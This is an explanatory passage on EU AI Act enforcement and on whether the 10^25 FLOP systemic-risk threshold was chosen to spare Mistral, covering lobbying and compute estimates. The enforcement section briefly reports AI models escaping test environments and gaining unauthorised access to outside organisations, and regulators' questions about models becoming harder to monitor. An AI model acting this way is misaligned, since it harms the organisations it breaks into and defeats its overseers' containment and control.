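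Critics had long worried that the office had too few staff for its existing work. Under a recital in the Omnibus, the Commission "should" give it adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The recital includes no figure and does not change the EU's budget procedure, so it is closer to an acknowledgement of the problem than a remedy.

### Enforcement since August 2026

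The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but makers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, soon after two developers had disclosed security breaches by their models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators in 2023, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*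 (高, 2026) reported his remarks in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of models in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

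Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply.

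In October, Virkkunen said the recipients of binding requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The report called the cases the first test of the Act's limits.

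By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This account comes from Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

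The Act may not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act excluded everything before release. The Commission's case is probably strongest where the model was already on the market when the company tested it, and weakest for a prototype that the company never released.

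On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports its sources' view that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

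Requests of this kind depend on honest answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society, two other organisations, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the heaviest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for training compute. The AI Office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, but none of these would easily reveal that a company had reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10^25 to train.

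## Was the threshold set to spare Mistral?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold left Mistral outside the systemic-risk tier in December 2023. Critics suspected that the negotiators had chosen the number to spare the company, and some expected it to benefit for years. Each claim needs its own evidence beyond the fact that Mistral was below the threshold.

### Which models were above the line

Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a model that anyone could download. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that it contains eight groups of parameters and uses only two of them for each token. About 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at a time, and only those count in the usual approximation. To reach the threshold, Mistral would have had to train it on

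10^25 ÷ (6 × 13 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 tokens

or about 130 trillion, more than eight times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B the following year. Mistral has not published the real figure, but it was certainly far lower. Even if all 47 billion parameters counted, the model would have needed some 35 trillion tokens.

Hardly any other company was above the line either. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) cited experts who thought only GPT-4 would qualify automatically. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said Google's Gemini might also qualify, and perhaps one or two other models.

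Hacker thought the threshold covered too few models. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), he argued that models trained with around 10^24 FLOP already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that companies should not be left to manage alone. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to that level, which he thought would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard. He also cited an estimate by the Future Society that complying would cost the makers of such models about 1 percent of their development budget, and thought Mistral could afford that.

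Mixtral strengthened Hacker's case, since it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks despite its small size. His *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) cited it as a sign that developers were getting more out of smaller models, which a compute threshold would miss.

But his lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP might well have missed Mixtral too, because the model would have needed about 13 trillion training tokens to reach it, a very large number for 2023. A threshold of 10^23, which would have taken only 1.3 trillion tokens to reach, would probably have caught it. Hacker did mention 10^23, but as the point from which the EU should ban companies from releasing models openly. That would have hurt Mistral badly, because it had built its reputation on doing so. The choice between 10^24 and 10^25 made little difference to the models Mistral had already published, but it mattered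 for the larger ones it had yet to build.

On the night of the deal, Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Spanish presidency, gave a different reason why Mistral would probably escape the rules for now. According to Deutsch, she said the company was still in the research and development phase, a strange description given that it had released a model in September. Her remark shows that Mistral came up in discussions of the deal, but it does not explain why the threshold was set at 10^25 FLOP.

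### Cédric O and the French government

Mistral was unusually well connected for a company founded in April 2023. Co-founder Cédric O had advised President Macron on the digital economy and then been secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He held his Mistral shares through his consulting firm and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing at which he testified under oath.

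Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, argues that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" against Parliament's rules. It reports that:

- Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act, little more than two months after its founding;
- O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness;
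- O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI;
- Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023.

Mistral and another French AI company, Dust, also attended a dinner with Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce something based on it the next. This is about as close as the published evidence comes to showing that a company's advice became French policy. But it concerns France's general attitude to the law, and nobody has produced a similar account for the threshold.

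O's change of roles also caused a dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory says that France's ethics authority for public officials had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told O on X in November 2023 that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolio. In the French Senate on 20 December, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act, and spoke of O's "spectacular enrichment".

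Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that policing conflicts of interest was the ethics authority's job. He said the government had listened to everyone concerned and followed only the general interest, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023). His answer does not rule out that Mistral was very persuasive, because a government can decide that helping a promising national company is in the general interest, and the French government openly thought so.

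Critics also accused O of changing his mind when he changed jobs. As a minister in 2022 he had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. At the hearing in May 2026 he insisted that his views had not changed "one iota". He said he had supported the original proposal, and that the rules he objected to had entered the discussion only in September 2023, when he was already at Mistral. His defence has some merit, because the 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and he still favours strict rules for risky uses. He told the Assemblée nationale he regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, including those that would affect his new company, which makes educational products for children.

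### Mistral's argument against regulating models

Mensch made Mistral's case in a November 2023 statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Mensch argued that a foundation model is an engine without a particular use. He said that programmers can write malware in the C language, and that governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C. He saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently.

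The comparison with C fits better when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because the developer then loses most control over it, just as the designers of C have no say in what people write with it. But unlike C, a capable language model can write malware itself, and its maker decides what to train it on, how to test it and which requests it should refuse. Hacker argued from the economics of law that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can do so at the lowest cost, which for faults in a model means its maker.

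On Mensch's argument, the law should have had no systemic-risk tier at any threshold. O took the same view in 2026, when he told the Assemblée nationale that rules triggered by a model's computing power made "no sense", although he said they were not a problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral. He would have accepted heavy obligations for companies with very large numbers of users. O was speaking years later and had an interest in the matter, but his testimony agrees with what Mistral said publicly in 2023. The company was then campaigning against binding rules for models, and there is no record of it asking for 10^25.

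### Breton's criticism and the Microsoft deal

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, publicly criticised Mistral in late November 2023. At an event held by the newspaper La Tribune in Marseille, he said that Mistral was lobbying, as companies do, but was defending its own business and not the public interest. He contrasted it with Kyutai, a new non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. His exact words are uncertain because the account in HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), on a technology company's blog, is second-hand and clumsily worded.

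Breton returned to the subject under oath in April 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026) records him as saying that people he knew well had influenced how France received the Act, and that their interests were "perhaps too aligned" with American positions. He did not name them. If his hostility in 2023 was sincere, his part of the Commission is less likely to have done Mistral a favour.

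In February 2024, Mistral, which had presented itself as Europe's alternative to the American companies, embarrassed its supporters by announcing a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest 15 million euros and offer Mistral's models on its servers. According to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law. People involved in the Act recalled that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

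The overlap is a good reason to distrust some of the talk about European sovereignty, but it is less useful for explaining the threshold. Microsoft was the main backer of OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was the one model that almost everyone placed above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was therefore a poor result for Microsoft if Mistral was secretly lobbying on its behalf.

### Why 10^25?

Several facts support the suspicion that the negotiators had Mistral in mind. France and Germany each had a company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and said so. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank IFRI later told RFI that France had wanted to protect "this French nugget" during the negotiations. The tiers were reportedly meant to reduce the burden on start-ups, and Mistral was the best known of these. Both companies were content with the outcome. Mistral's Arthur Mensch told Le Monde that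 the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, praised improvements "on the finish line", as Corporate Europe Observatory points out.

These facts fit a general wish to go easy on smaller companies at least as well as they fit a threshold chosen for one of them. Mistral's satisfaction afterwards is also weak evidence, because a company that had feared Parliament's Article 28b would have welcomed almost any high threshold.

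The drafting history suggests that the threshold was not set to spare Mistral. The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November put it at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the American executive order of October 2023, above which developers had to report their models and test results to the government. Eight days after that draft, the EU figure was 10^25, a tenth of that. A negotiator trying to keep Mistral out of the tier for as long as possible would have wanted to leave it at 10^26. Someone may have asked for 10^24 and France or an ally may have insisted on 10^25, but the available drafts show no such exchange.

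France's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation well either. It opposed any binding tier in November, kept resisting after the deal, and asked for a reassessment of the threshold when it voted for the Act. If France had just obtained the threshold it wanted, it would have had little reason to keep resisting or to ask for a reassessment.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so staying under 10^25 FLOP never guaranteed that a model would avoid the systemic-risk tier. But this power mattered little for Mixtral in 2023, because Mixtral competed with GPT-3.5, which was already a generation behind the models that the Commission would have had to compare Mixtral with.

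Two other parts of the deal helped companies like Mistral more than the threshold did. The exemption for open-source models below the threshold relieved Mistral, and also Meta, of most documentation duties for the models they gave away. The negotiators also dropped the automatic test of 10,000 business users. Neither change proves that anyone was acting for Mistral, but both are more plausible as favours than the FLOP threshold.

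Neither the negotiators nor the Commission has given a public explanation that settles why the threshold was 10^25 FLOP. The Commission describes it as an initial threshold, but that does not explain where the number came from. Most likely, the negotiators chose it to include GPT-4. The tier was for models as capable as the most advanced ones, which in December 2023 meant GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have left the tier empty when the Act was agreed, while 10^25 covered GPT-4 and almost nothing else. This explanation fits the drafts and the reported aim of the talks, but it is an inference.

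### Mistral crosses the threshold

If the number was meant to protect Mistral, it did so badly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out in March 2024 what a training run of that size would cost. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costing $2 an hour:

10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours ≈ $7 million

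Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of about $10.4 million. By the same method, a run at the American threshold of 10^26 would cost $104 million. Mistral's first funding round, in June 2023, would have paid for about ten runs at the EU threshold. Clark guessed that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, had already cost more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected.

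Clark's company makes models that fall under both sets of rules, and his estimate assumes efficient training in a low-precision number format. But he was soon proved right about the direction. In July 2024, less than eight months after the deal, Mistral released Mistral Large 2, and the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists it alongside OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's estimate is plausible because the model has 123 billion parameters, all of them active, and would have reached the threshold with about 13.6 trillion training tokens, slightly fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1, which was released the same month.

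Mistral had therefore crossed the threshold before the Act entered into force, and a year before the duties applied to anyone. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold had once covered only GPT-4, but it now covered the main models of a dozen companies.

Estimates are harder for Mistral's newer models. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, is again a mixture of experts, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Training it on about 41 trillion tokens would have taken 10^25 FLOP. Mistral says it used 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At 10^15 operations per second each and 40 percent efficiency, those chips would take a little over three months to perform that much computation. A company of Mistral's size could manage both that much data and that much training time, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

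Mistral has signed the whole code of practice, including the safety and security chapter. The Commission has not published its list, so it is not public whether Mistral has notified it of any model. Mistral Large 2 was on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. A later model above the threshold would not get this grace period.

Mistral no longer treats the Act as a threat to its existence. In May 2026, Mensch told a committee of the French parliament that the company had 1,000 employees and would spend 1 billion euros on research and development that year. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), five of those employees worked on compliance with all its legal obligations, including data protection and copyright. Mensch called this tiresome but manageable for a company of Mistral's size, and said the same rules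 would frighten off someone starting out. The systemic-risk tier's extra duties raise this worry mainly for young companies that can already spend millions on a single training run, as Mistral could in 2023.

The Commission is still reviewing the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly take Mistral Large 2 out of the tier, because a model of that size would need about 136 trillion training tokens to reach it. But Mistral might not stay out for long, since by Clark's estimate a 10^26 training run costs about a tenth of what the company now spends on research in a year.
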